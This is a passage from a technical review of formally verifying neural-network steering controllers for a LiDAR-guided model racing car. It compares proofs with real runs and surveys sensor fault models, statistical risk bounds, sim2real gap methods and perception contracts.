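| Training, units per layer | Network | Verified (preprint) | Verified (published) | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 | 2 | Yes | Yes | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
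| DDPG, 64 | 3 | No | No | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 | 1 | No | Yes | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 | 2 | No | Yes | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 | 3 | No | No | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 | 2 | Yes | Yes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 | 3 | Yes | Yes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 | 2 | Yes | Yes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 (published: 5) |
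| TD3, 128 | 3 | No | Yes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Total | | 7 | 10 | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 (published: 72) |

Waite and colleagues, who reused the recordings, list the disputed result as 90% safe, as the preprint does. They also write that all 12 networks had passed verification, but neither version's table supports this. The published version also gives much longer verification times for the larger networks, roughly 4 to 6 hours for each piece of the starting range, compared with 1 to 1.7 hours in the preprint.

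With the surfaces covered, 91% of runs were safe. Without the covers, 63% were safe, or 60% by the published count. Of two networks that both versions list as verified, one was safe in none of its ten runs without covers and the other in two. Their proofs assume ideal rays, which the real car did not receive.

### Did verification predict safe driving?

Ivanov and colleagues conclude from the covered runs that verification is "strongly correlated with safe performance". Grouping the runs by verification result tests this conclusion.

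| Hallway and version | Verified networks | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Covered, preprint | 64 of 70 (91%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Covered, published | 90 of 100 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Uncovered, preprint | 47 of 70 (67%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| Uncovered, published | 64 of 100 (64%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

In the covered runs, networks that failed verification drove about as safely as those that passed, and slightly more safely in the published version. All 12 networks usually got round the corner when most rays behaved normally.

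The sample is too small to rule out a real difference. Even if every run were independent, the preprint's covered results would be compatible with verified networks being 12 percentage points safer or 9 points less safe. Runs of the same network also share its weaknesses, so 120 runs of 12 networks provide less information than one run each of 120 networks would.

In the uncovered hallway, the verified networks did better than those that failed verification. But only two networks failed verification in the published version. One was safe in eight of its ten runs and the other crashed every time, so the 24-point gap depends heavily on the network that always crashed.

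The networks differed more clearly by training method. According to the preprint, the TD3 networks were safe in 54 of 60 runs with the surfaces uncovered, and the DDPG networks in 22 of 60. With the surfaces covered, the counts were 55 for TD3 and 54 for DDPG. TD3 may produce networks that cope better with missing rays, but six networks of each kind, all tested in one hallway, are not enough to establish this.

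In the preprint, only the proofs for the two verified DDPG networks needed the smaller 0.2 cm pieces, which looked like another possible warning sign. But the published version lists the second of these networks as passing with 0.5 cm pieces, and that network still crashed in eight of its ten uncovered runs.

Ten runs can still answer some questions. The first DDPG network was safe in nine of ten runs with the surfaces covered and in none of ten with them uncovered. If covering them made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about once in 8,000 times. Ten runs without a crash, however, would not be enough to establish that the crash rate is low.

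In the covered hallway, verified networks crashed six times in the preprint's 70 runs, and each crash means that some condition of the proof did not hold. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to LiDAR faults that remained after they had covered the surfaces.

### Five missing rays

To check this explanation, the team returned to the simulator and removed five rays at random around the turn to imitate a scan that had led to a real crash. The ideal model records a missing ray as 5 m, the maximum range.

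| Network | Safe in simulation with five rays missing | Safe in real uncovered runs |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64, network 1 | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128, network 2 | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64, network 1 | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128, network 1 | 83% | 9 of 10 |

Missing rays are therefore enough to make these networks crash. In simulation, as in the hallway, the two DDPG networks were less safe than the two TD3 networks. The simulated percentages differ from the real ones, but ten runs are too few to tell whether the difference is more than chance. For example, a network that is safe 24% of the time would crash in all ten runs about 6% of the time.

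The replay explains the crashes better than it predicts new ones, because the team chose the fault pattern after looking at a crash. The team also could not train a network to tolerate such faults, even by adding measurement noise and varying the starting positions during training. A missing ray can change a reading by metres, compared with centimetres for ordinary noise.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

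Crash investigators have to determine whether the measurements were at fault or the robot responded wrongly to correct ones. In a recent case of faulty measurement, the RESILIENCE lander, built by the Japanese company ispace, hit the Moon too fast on 6 June 2025. ispace (2025) found that the lander's laser rangefinder had delivered valid readings too late for it to slow down. The company ruled out the guidance software and the propulsion system as causes and found no mounting error. It concluded that the rangefinder had probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected.

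According to Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing*, contact with ispace's lander ended when it was 193 m above the lunar surface and moving at 42 m/s, less than five seconds from impact at that speed. A rangefinder measures only one distance at a time, but a planar scanner could fail in the same way if its readings arrived too late for the robot to stop.

The cause is less clear for two Amazon delivery drones that crashed in Oregon in December 2024. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that faulty LiDAR readings caused the drones' software to register a landing and cut the power while one drone was 66 m up and the other 56 m. Citing documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the article says that a software update had made the sensors more prone to false readings in rain.

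FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, however, says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB record for one of the drones, gives the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update. The altitude reading was wrong before any decision to cut the power, but the error apparently came from the software change rather than the optics.

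The drones also show that too short a reading can be dangerous. They switched off their motors in mid-air, whereas a car that detects a false obstacle brakes. FLYING also reports that Amazon suspended its drone service in early 2025 over concerns that desert dust was interfering with the altitude sensors.

Two recent recalls of driverless cars are weaker evidence about sensors. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 Zoox robotaxis whose software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke at emergency scenes. The recall describes a software defect, so it does not show that a scan was at fault, although smoke can affect a LiDAR. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that could detect a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slow down for it but might not stop, so their sensors appear to have worked.

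None of these cases shows a bad LiDAR scan causing a ground robot to crash. The racing-car trials are more direct evidence of that.

### A test procedure

A useful test starts with single rays and then moves to complete runs, because the size of an error in one ray does not reliably predict whether it will affect the steering.

The tester first needs to know the scanner's position and heading without relying on the scan. *Tiny LiDARs for Manipulator Self-Awareness* (2025) used a robot arm to move small laser sensors to distances of 20 to 800 mm from a target, then around it in 50° arcs. The arm's position gives the true distance for every reading. The experiment varied only distance and angle, so a test for a particular building would also have to include the building's glass doors, metal panels and dark furniture.

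The tester needs to measure the scanner's heading with special care. For a ray at 75° to the perpendicular of a wall 1 m away, a heading error of 0.2° changes the expected distance by 5 cm. If the tester cannot measure the heading that precisely, an apparent sensor error may come from the heading measurement instead.

Waite and colleagues' recordings had no measured positions, so they estimated them with a particle filter, which tries many possible positions and favours those whose predicted scans match the real one. Their filter used the ideal LiDAR model, which can hide errors. For instance, if every ray straight ahead reads 5 cm too long, the filter may place the car 5 cm further back, so the error would not show up.

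The tester then records many scans at each position. A fault that affects 1% of readings has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 299 independent scans, which take about 7.5 seconds at 40 scans per second. But a mirror that deflects a ray from one position may do so in every scan, and may not deflect it at all when the scanner is a few centimetres away. Recording more scans at one position therefore can't replace testing more positions, especially around corners.

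The ray-by-ray comparison subtracts the ideal distance from the measured one, so a positive error means the scanner measured too far. Readings at the maximum range need to be counted separately. Averaging can hide a large error on a single ray. If one of 21 rays reads 3 m too long and the rest are perfect, the average error is only 14 cm. Waite and colleagues instead flagged each ray whose error exceeded a threshold. They ignored the sign of the error, so their flags alone don't show whether the scanner missed a wall or reported an obstacle that isn't there.

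Next, the tester gives the controller the real scan and the ideal scan for the same position and compares the two commands. Waite and colleagues found that ideal scans could produce markedly different steering from real ones. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* summarises such differences with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of commands would have to shift to match the other. For six racing-car networks, whose commands range from −15 to 15, the distance between commands from ideal and real scans was 2.0 to 7.6. A model that only dropped rays did hardly any better, at 2.0 to 7.9.

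The Wasserstein distance compares only the overall distribution of commands. If the real scans led to a left turn wherever the ideal ones led to a right turn, and vice versa, the distance could still be zero. Comparing commands position by position avoids this problem.

The last step is to drive the robot at its normal speed and compare its path with the simulated one. Only this step reveals delay, distortion during a sweep and how small steering errors build up. The tester should record the smallest distance to a wall in each run as well as the number of crashes, because the proof is about clearance and a crash count omits near misses.

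Results from the ideal model poorly predict which controller will do best in this step. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* compared six networks, with 50,000 simulated runs each, by the minimum clearance each network kept in all but its worst 10% of runs. The network that ranked first with ideal scans came last when a learned fault model supplied the scans, and the network that had ranked fifth came first.

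## Putting sensor faults into the proof

If a safety theorem assumes an ideal sensor, it no longer applies to the car when a single ray is missing. To include faults, the verifier has to replace the ideal scan with a broader model, and the choice of model determines what a successful check proves.

| Sensor model | What it adds to the ideal scan | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded noise | An error up to a fixed size on every ray | No collision under any such errors |
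| Limited number of missing rays | Up to k rays read the maximum range | No collision, whichever rays are missing |
| Beam mixture | A probability for every reading | A limit on the collision probability, if the assumed probabilities are right |
| Learned fault model | Missing rays wherever a trained network predicts them | No collision, if real faults follow the network |
| Sampled faults | Random faults in many simulated runs | A bound on the risk under those faults, at a chosen confidence |
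| Measured gap | A disturbance as large as the recorded differences | Safety of the model with that disturbance |

### Bounded noise

The simplest extension gives each ray i its own error:

y_i = g_i(x) + w_i, with |w_i| ≤ W.

W is 4 cm for a scanner accurate to ±40 mm. The verifier treats the errors as extra uncertain quantities, and the proof covers every combination of them, including the one that does the most harm to the steering.

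A dropped ray does not fit this description. Suppose the car is in the middle of its 1.5 m wide hallway and the ray pointing straight at the side wall is dropped. The ray should read 0.75 m but reads 5 m, so W has to be at least 4.25 m. That bound applies to all 21 rays at every step, so almost any ray could read almost anything from 0 to 5 m. The verifier then has to consider a scan in which every ray reads 5 m and no wall is visible, and no controller can steer round a corner with so little information.

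Allowing only errors that lengthen a reading does not solve the problem, because it still permits the empty-field scan. It also permits a reading of 2.7 m from the side wall, which a dropped ray never produces.

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) tests the two kinds of fault separately on one of the 21-ray racing-car networks. In some tests three or five rays are missing, and in others the readings have random noise of up to 0.9 or 1.0.

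### Counting the missing rays

A more accurate set allows each ray either its ideal reading, with a small error, or the maximum range, and limits how many rays can be missing. If exactly five of 21 rays are missing, the number of possible patterns is

(21 × 20 × 19 × 18 × 17) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 20,349.

If the same five rays stay missing for the whole run, the verifier could in principle repeat the proof for each possible set of five missing rays. With the starting range split into 40 pieces that each take an hour, this would take about 93 years on one processor, or a little over a year on 80.

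But the pattern can change at every step as the car moves. Two steps allow 414 million combinations, and three allow more than 8 trillion. For the 70 steps of the racing-car proof, the number has 302 digits.

The verifier could stop this growth by merging all the possible states into one set after each step. But if some patterns produce full left steering and others full right, the range of possible headings widens by about 16° in a single step at top speed, and the set would reach the walls within a few steps.

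The claim is also false for the existing networks, so no amount of computing can prove that they are safe for every pattern of missing rays. In the simulator, randomly removing five rays around the turn made even the best of the four networks crash in 17% of runs.

A narrower claim may be true. If a single shiny panel causes the fault, the missing rays are probably adjacent, and 21 rays contain only 17 groups of five adjacent rays. The panel stays in one place, so the car's position and heading largely determine which rays it affects. If a model predicts the missing rays from the state, only one pattern needs to be checked in each state.

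### The four-part beam model

Robotics already had a standard model of faulty readings, which was developed for locating a robot on a map. *Probabilistic Robotics* (Thrun, Burgard and Fox, 2005) gives each ray's reading a probability distribution with four parts. Here z is the reading, z* the ideal distance and R the maximum range.

| Cause | Distribution of the reading |
|---|---|
| Correct hit | A narrow bell curve around z*, with standard deviation σ |
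| Unexpected object in front of the wall | Proportional to e^(−λz) between 0 and z* |
| No return | Always exactly R |
| Unexplained | Equally likely anywhere from 0 to R |

The full model is a weighted average:

p(z) = a_hit·p_hit(z) + a_short·p_short(z) + a_max·p_max(z) + a_rand·p_rand(z),

where the four weights add up to 1. Short readings become rarer with distance because a nearby person hides anyone further away.

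A program can estimate the weights, σ and λ from recorded data. It starts with a guess at their values and calculates how likely each of the four causes is to have produced each reading. It then re-estimates the values from those probabilities and repeats the two steps. Thrun and colleagues report that a dozen rounds are usually enough.

De Laet, De Schutter and Bruyninckx (2014), in *A Rigorously Bayesian Beam Model and an Adaptive Full Scan Model*, derive the short readings from explicit assumptions about objects that are not on the map. In their model, the probability of n such objects along a ray is (1 − p)·pⁿ, and each object is equally likely to be at any distance up to R. If the wall stands at a fraction u of the maximum range, it follows that something blocks it with probability

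p·u / (1 − p + p·u).

With p = 0.1 and a 5 m range, this gives 4% for a wall at 2 m and 8% for a wall at 4 m. On the textbook's office recordings, their model fit the laser or sonar readings more closely than the original did, averaging 0.48 instead of 0.65 on a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The improvement concerns early returns, though, and the weight for missing returns is still a constant, whatever the wall is made of. De Laet and colleagues note that surface properties are hard to estimate reliably, so most such models use geometry alone.

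The mixture cannot support a worst-case proof, because its unexplained part gives every reading from 0 to R some probability in every state, so any scan could come from any state. It can only support claims about how likely a collision is, and those claims depend on how the model combines the rays.

### Rays that fail together

Thrun and colleagues calculate the probability of a whole scan by multiplying the probabilities of its rays. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they say is true only in the ideal case. A person standing close to the robot, for example, blocks several neighbouring rays.

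A reflective wall has the same effect, and a proof that assumes independent failures can badly underestimate the danger. Suppose each of 21 rays is missing 5% of the time. If the rays fail independently, five or more are missing in about one scan in 310. If one polished panel causes all the failures and always removes five neighbouring rays together, the same 5% average means five rays are missing in 21% of scans, about 65 times as often.

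Assuming that missing rays are independent from scan to scan causes a similar error. If a particular ray had an independent 5% chance of being missing from each scan, it would be missing from five scans in a row only once in 3.2 million times. But a panel can hide the same stretch of wall in every scan until the car has passed it.

For localisation, Thrun and colleagues suggest using fewer rays, such as 8 out of 360, or raising each ray's probability to a power below 1. Both changes stop the robot from becoming too confident about its position. Neither describes which rays go missing together, and a safety calculation needs that information.

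Programs that generate realistic LiDAR scans for driving simulators also have to predict missing rays. *A Probabilistic Formulation of LiDAR Mapping with Neural Radiance Fields* (2024) trains a network to estimate, from the scanner's position and a ray's direction, whether the ray will return. *LiDAR4D* (2024) describes point-by-point predictions as noisy and unreliable, so it adds a second network that takes the whole scan as input and keeps the pattern of missing rays consistent across neighbouring areas.

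### Learning where rays go missing

Waite and colleagues include a learned fault model in a closed-loop proof. They keep the faults separate from the ideal model, so one ideal model can work for several buildings with the same layout, each with its own fault model.

They treat two kinds of fault differently. Smooth noise changes gradually from one state to the next. It can be large, as when dim light darkens a whole camera image, but a neural network can learn to reproduce it. In a simulated test with a camera-guided car climbing a hill, they trained networks to add blur and contrast changes to the images. The proof then succeeded for every tested range of starting positions and noise levels.

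Discontinuous noise, such as a missing ray, appears and disappears abruptly. A neural network's output varies continuously, so a network trained to generate faulty readings also produces all the distances between the wall and the maximum range. These false intermediate readings would make the proof much harder.

Waite and colleagues therefore use a classifier, a network that predicts whether each of the 21 rays will be wrong, given the car's position, heading and ideal scan. The model sets the rays predicted to be wrong to 5 m and leaves the others at their ideal distances.

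The training data came from 115 of the real racing-car runs. Waite and colleagues labelled rays as faulty using the error threshold that made the modelled scans most similar to the real ones. They trained classifiers of five sizes and counted a prediction as correct only if it classified all 21 rays correctly, because one misclassified ray can change the steering considerably.

They also tested how the classifiers affect steering and safety. One test compared the steering commands a controller gives for modelled and real scans. Another compared the share of safe runs in simulation with the share on the real car. The last column below shows the difference between these two shares, averaged over the 12 controllers.

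| Classifier (layers × units) | Scans with all 21 rays correct | Average difference in safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 61% | 14 percentage points |
| 4 × 100 | 77% | 15 |
| 5 × 100 | 87% | 15 |
| 6 × 100 | 98% | 14 |
| 6 × 200 | 100% | 15 |

The error in the steering commands fell by 84% from the smallest classifier to the largest, but the predictions of safe driving did not improve. Ten real runs per controller are too few to measure small improvements. However, the second DDPG network with 128 units per layer was safe in 40% of its real runs and 84% to 89% of its simulated ones, a difference too large to blame on chance. If its true rate were 88%, four or fewer safe runs would occur in only about one of every 2,500 sets of ten runs.

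The models were still useful for finding bad controllers. All five gave their lowest scores to the three networks that had crashed most often in the hallway.

### What the proof covers

For the proof, Waite and colleagues added a denoiser, a small network that estimates the ideal scan from the faulty one. The original controller then steers using this estimate. The closed loop now contains three networks: the fault model, the denoiser and the controller.

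The verification used the 5 × 100 classifier and one of the TD3 controllers, with the car starting in the same 20 cm range as before. The Verisig program proved that the car gets round the corner without crashing and is well into the next hallway after 70 steps.

This took far more computing than the proof with ideal rays. Verisig had to divide the range into 8,236 pieces, most of them 0.025 mm wide, compared with 5 mm for most of the earlier proofs. Each piece took three hours on average, for a total of 2.8 years of processor time. When Verisig could not determine whether the classifier would flag a ray, it followed both possibilities, which produced an average of about seven branches per piece.

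The proof covers every fault pattern that the classifier produces in the reachable states, but it does not show that the real scanner produces the same patterns. Even on its own training data, the chosen classifier got at least one ray wrong in 13% of scans. If these mistakes were independent from scan to scan, the chance of 70 correct scans in a row would be about 1 in 17,000. The theorem does not cover a run that contains a wrong prediction, though such a run need not end in a crash.

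The accuracy on new scans is unknown because Waite and colleagues trained on all 115 runs, leaving none for testing. They argue that the simulated runs partly make up for this, since the simulated car reaches states absent from the recordings. But those runs can only be compared with the real crash rates, which does not check individual fault patterns.

The model also simplifies sensor faults. It always predicts the same faults in the same state, although a real ray may fail only some of the time. It sets every flagged ray to 5 m, even if the real reading was too short, and assumes the remaining rays have no error. If someone moves a metal cabinet, the classifier has to be retrained for the hallway.

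Waite and colleagues suggest bounding the steering-command errors statistically and including the bound in the proof. The bound would have to be large, because the error with the learned model occasionally reached 30°, the full steering range. They also left testing the denoiser on the real car to future work.

### Risk from sampled runs

Engineers already train and test robots by simulating random faults, which avoids the need to check every fault pattern. *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) trains its robot with a fault model based on measurements of the robot's own LiDAR. The model adds 2 cm of noise. At the edges of objects, it removes 5% of readings and moves another 20% towards the background. It also drops or corrupts 1% of all returns and freezes 10% of scans to imitate delay.

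The choice of faults limits what such a test can show. *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026) tests a simulated racing car with 5 cm noise, a 200 ms delay and a 30% chance of losing each scan. The previous scan replaces a lost one, so the controller receives old distances but never a false gap in a wall. Passing this test would therefore not show that the car can cope with missing rays.

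*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, by Matthew Cleaveland and colleagues, derives a statistical guarantee from simulated runs. Each run gets a score Z, the required clearance minus the smallest distance to a wall during the run. A score of −0.1 m means the car always stayed at least 10 cm beyond the required clearance, and a score of 0.1 m means it came 10 cm too close.

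Two measures summarise the costs. The value-at-risk at level β is the smallest number that the cost stays at or below with probability at least β. At β = 0.9 it is the cost at the edge of the worst tenth of runs. The conditional value-at-risk is the average cost within that tenth:

CVaR_β(Z) = the smallest value, over all a, of a + E[max(Z − a, 0)] / (1 − β),

where E means the average over all runs.

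A limited sample may contain too few bad runs, so the method corrects for bad luck. For N runs and a permitted error probability δ, it reads the value-at-risk from the sample at the higher level β + c, where

c = √( ln(π²N² / 3δ) / 2N ).

With the study's N = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, c is about 0.016. So, with 95% confidence, the 91.6% level of the sample is an upper bound on the true 90% level. With fewer than about 890 runs, β + c exceeds 1 and the method gives no bound.

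Cleaveland and colleagues computed bounds on both measures for six racing-car networks under three LiDAR models. The first model added only small random noise. The second also removed five randomly chosen rays for the whole run. The third produced scans with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to imitate real examples while a second network is trained to detect the imitations. This GAN learned from the real racing-car scans and generated varying scans for each estimated position of the car.

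The table gives the bounds in centimetres, with the value-at-risk first and the conditional value-at-risk second. Negative numbers are safe.

| Network | Noise only | Five rays missing | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DDPG, 64) | −9.1 / −8.0 | 11.1 / 15.2 | 12.2 / 16.7 |
| 2 (TD3, 64) | −5.9 / −4.4 | 8.4 / 12.6 | 8.5 / 12.1 |
| 3 (DDPG, 128) | −3.7 / −3.0 | 16.5 / 20.1 | 11.9 / 18.4 |
| 4 (DDPG, 64) | −9.1 / −7.9 | 2.6 / 10.6 | 10.6 / 15.2 |
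| 5 (TD3, 128) | −6.7 / −5.6 | 4.1 / 9.5 | 8.0 / 10.6 |
| 6 (TD3, 64) | −5.0 / −4.4 | 3.0 / 7.8 | 5.5 / 10.3 |

Every network met the requirement with noise alone, and none did with missing rays or GAN scans. Network 4 shows why the average of the worst runs matters. With five rays missing, it had the lowest value-at-risk, but its worst tenth of runs was worse on average than that of networks 5 and 6. With GAN scans, it did worse than those two networks on both measures.

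The GAN was the most realistic of the three models. The Wasserstein distance between steering commands from its scans and those from real scans was 0.9 to 2.4, less than half the distance for either of the other models for every network. But the comparison used only the straight part of the hallway, and for network 5 the two sets of commands still looked quite different. The 95% confidence accounts for an unlucky sample of simulated runs but not for errors in the GAN.

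Cleaveland and colleagues also bound the risk in one system using runs of another. If Γ is the largest distance between matching runs of the two systems, then

risk in the second system ≤ risk in the first system + risk of Γ.

They tested this on 5,000 pairs of runs, each with five missing rays in one run and GAN scans in the other. The bounds on the value-at-risk were between 0.81 m and 2.02 m, while direct estimates were at most 0.12 m. Even the smallest bound does not rule out hitting the wall in a hallway 1.5 m wide. The bounds did identify the two best networks. However, matching runs need the same random events in both systems, which is easy to arrange between two simulators but may be impossible with a real car.

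### Adding the measured gap as a disturbance

A verifier can also measure how far the real robot departs from its model and add that difference to the model, without explaining what caused it. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, put the robot in a random state, give it a random command and compare its next state with the model's prediction. They repeat this N times and take the largest difference, Λ. The new model is

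x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + d(k), with ‖d(k)‖ ≤ Λ.

Suppose more than a fraction ε of all possible differences are larger than Λ. Then the chance that N independent samples include none of these larger differences is at most (1 − ε)^N. So with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new difference is at most Λ with probability at least 1 − ε.

For a small wheeled robot, 600 samples gave Λ = 0.198, in a norm that combines position and heading. With ε = 0.005, the confidence is 1 − 0.995^600, or 95%. Akella and colleagues then collected 1,800 more samples, and Λ exceeded the 99.5th percentile of the full set. They tuned controllers for this robot and a four-legged one entirely in the new model. In tests with randomly placed obstacles, all 40 runs of the wheeled robot and all 10 of the four-legged one succeeded.

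The bound covers a single step. If each step independently stays within Λ with probability 99.5%, all 70 steps of a run do so only 70% of the time. To get 99% for the whole run by adding up each step's risk, ε has to be 0.01/70, which requires about 21,000 samples. The bound also applies only if the states in the run resemble the sampled ones.

The simulation draws a new random disturbance at every step, so the disturbances partly cancel out. A real error, such as one from a misaligned wheel, may push the robot the same way at every step and carry it further off course than in the simulated runs.

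Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, replace the single number with a function that can be small in some states and large in others. They compare the model with a more detailed simulator on a grid of states and commands, then train a network γ to stay above every recorded difference. To cover the points between the grid points, they add a constant L:

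|f_sim(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u) + L.

L depends on the grid spacing and on how quickly γ and the true difference can change. The result covers every state and command, so it has no confidence level. But it assumes a limit on how quickly the true difference changes, and Sangeerth and Jagtap estimate that limit from a finite number of samples.

In their test, a wheeled robot hit an obstacle in the detailed simulator when its controller was designed from the simple model, but reached its target when the design included the gap. However, the margin was large compared with the 0.30 m that the robot can move in one direction in one step. The network's part of the bound was up to 0.11 m in that direction, and L is about 0.20 m when calculated from the published constants, so together they can exceed the robot's movement. The comparison was also between two simulations, and tests on a real robot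 remain future work.

Both methods assume the robot's state is known, so neither has a LiDAR in the loop. A verifier could still apply them by comparing the steering commands produced from real and ideal scans. But a few missing rays might turn full left steering into full right, and a single bound Λ would then have to be large enough to allow any command in any state. A gap function could confine the large errors to the places where rays go missing. Its guarantee would still fail there, because it requires the gap to change gradually, and near the edge of a shiny panel a movement of a few millimetres can change a reading by metres.

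## Replacing the scan with a bound on perception error

Predicting which rays will go missing is hard, but a verifier may not need to. If the software first turns the scan into a few estimates, such as the car's heading and its distance from a planned path, and steers by those alone, the proof only has to cover errors in the estimates. The dynamics f stay the same, and the other two equations of the closed loop become

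z(k) = q(x(k)) + v(k)

u(k) = c(z(k))

Here q(x) is the true value of the estimated quantities, z is the estimate, v is the perception error, and c is the rule that turns the estimate into a command. The scanner, the walls and the estimator no longer appear separately, because v includes their combined effect. The verifier assumes a limit on v and proves that the loop is safe for every error within that limit.

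The verifier can then use two uncertain numbers instead of 21 distances, so it doesn't have to compute which wall each ray hits. The network that produces the estimates can be any size, because nobody has to analyse it. The limit on their error can also be much tighter than a limit on each ray's error, because an estimator that combines all 21 rays may still place the car within a few centimetres when a dropped ray is wrong by metres.

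The original racing-car networks turned distances directly into a steering angle, so this approach needs a different design. It also needs evidence that real errors stay within the bound.

### The two obligations of a perception contract

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a perception contract as a map M that gives a set of allowed outputs M(x) for each state x. It has to meet two obligations:

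- Conformance: in every state and environment covered, the real perception output lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the closed loop is safe if perception may return any output in M(x).

Suppose a robot must stay in a strip within 40 cm of a hallway's centre line. At each step it estimates its offset y with error v and moves sideways to cancel half the estimate, so its new offset is y − (y + v)/2 = (y − v)/2. This is at most 40 cm in either direction whenever |v| ≤ 0.8 m − |y|. A contract with this limit meets the correctness obligation. It allows an error of 80 cm when the robot is on the centre line but only 40 cm at the edge of the strip. To meet the conformance obligation, one must show that the real estimator stays within the limit. If it does, the strip is an invariant and the guarantee has no time limit.

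Either obligation is easy to meet alone. A contract that allows every output always contains the estimator's actual output, but it usually permits outputs that cause a crash. Allowing only the true value makes safety easy to prove, but no real estimator conforms to such a contract.

### A contract for keeping in lane

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) start from correctness and then measure conformance. Their main example is a simulated electric vehicle that uses a camera to estimate its offset d from the lane centre and the difference ψ between its heading and the lane's direction. The vehicle steers by ψ + arctan(K·d/s), up to a maximum angle, where s is its speed and K is a constant.

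They require that the size of this same expression, computed from the true values, never increases from one step to the next. This is stricter than staying in the lane, but they can check it one step at a time.

They divide offsets of up to 1.2 m and headings of up to 15° either way into 40, 80 or 160 cells. For each cell, they collect at least 300 simulated camera images on roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. A linear regression then predicts the network's typical estimate from the true value. For example, if the network tends to place the vehicle 10 cm too far left, the centre of the allowed set moves 10 cm left.

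An optimisation program then finds the smallest distance from this centre to any estimate that would break the requirement for any state in the cell. The contract allows every estimate closer than that. Finally, the tool CBMC verifies the contract together with the C code for the controller and the vehicle's motion.

In the finest division, the contract contained more than 90% of the real estimates in several cells. In other cells, the allowed set was too small to contain many of them. Some of these cells lay around the lane centre, where the tracking error is nearly zero, so even a slight perception error can increase it. Others lay along a diagonal where the offset and heading cancel out, so the correct steering angle is zero and a perception error makes the vehicle steer when it should not.

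These violations don't show that the vehicle would leave its lane. When Hsieh and colleagues measured the tracking error by offset alone, the weak cells moved to a band along the lane centre, and when they used the combined size of the offset and heading errors, the weak cells shrank to a spot around zero. The violations were therefore due at least partly to the requirement, not just the camera. Smaller cells helped, as did testing only on two-lane roads, where the estimates varied less.

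A cell with 90% conformance does not give a 90% probability of safety, because the test images came from positions spread evenly over each cell, while a moving vehicle visits some positions far more often than others. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises this line of work for relying on measured precision without a formal bound on how often the contract holds.

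### A contract for landing an aircraft

Li and colleagues work in the opposite order, fitting the contract to data before checking safety. Their simulated aircraft starts its approach 2.3 km from touchdown. A neural network finds known runway points in the camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway.

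The environment has two parameters, ambient brightness and sun angle. The program samples states and environments, fits a typical estimate for each state, and fits a radius around it that contains a chosen share of the actual estimates. If the reachable set under this contract partly leaves the boxes, the program splits the starting set, drops the lighting conditions in which perception is worst, and fits a new contract.

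After 12 rounds, the program found a contract that kept the reachable set inside the boxes and contained 92.4% of the sampled estimates. It had removed most conditions with very dim or very bright ambient light, as well as some with nearly normal brightness in which glare from the sun hid the runway markings. At the same sun angles, perception worked well in dimmer ambient light because the sun made up for the dimness.

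To turn a measured share p̂ into a claim about the true share p, Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ),

where n is the number of samples. For 40,000 samples and δ = 0.1%, the correction is 0.9 percentage points. However, the inequality applies to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, and their program fits the contract to the same samples. A separate test set would avoid this problem.

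They ran 30 new landings in the permitted lighting. All 30 stayed within the required boxes, but one left the computed reachable set. Of about 30,000 estimates in these runs, 98.6% conformed to the contract. Violations averaged about 14 per landing, although they may have clustered in a few runs. The theorem requires every estimate to conform, so it does not cover a landing with even one violation. In the lighting conditions that the program had removed, 8 of 10 simulated landings left the boxes.

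The second example, a drone flying through gates, shows the same gap between the theorem and the tests. The contract contained only 72.4% of the sampled estimates, yet all 20 simulated flights in the permitted conditions stayed inside the computed set.

### Correcting the estimate while driving

A contract gives the possible estimates for a known state, but a moving vehicle knows only the estimate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore use the contract in reverse. For an estimate z, they compute every state that could have produced it,

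M⁻¹(z) = all x for which z lies in M(x).

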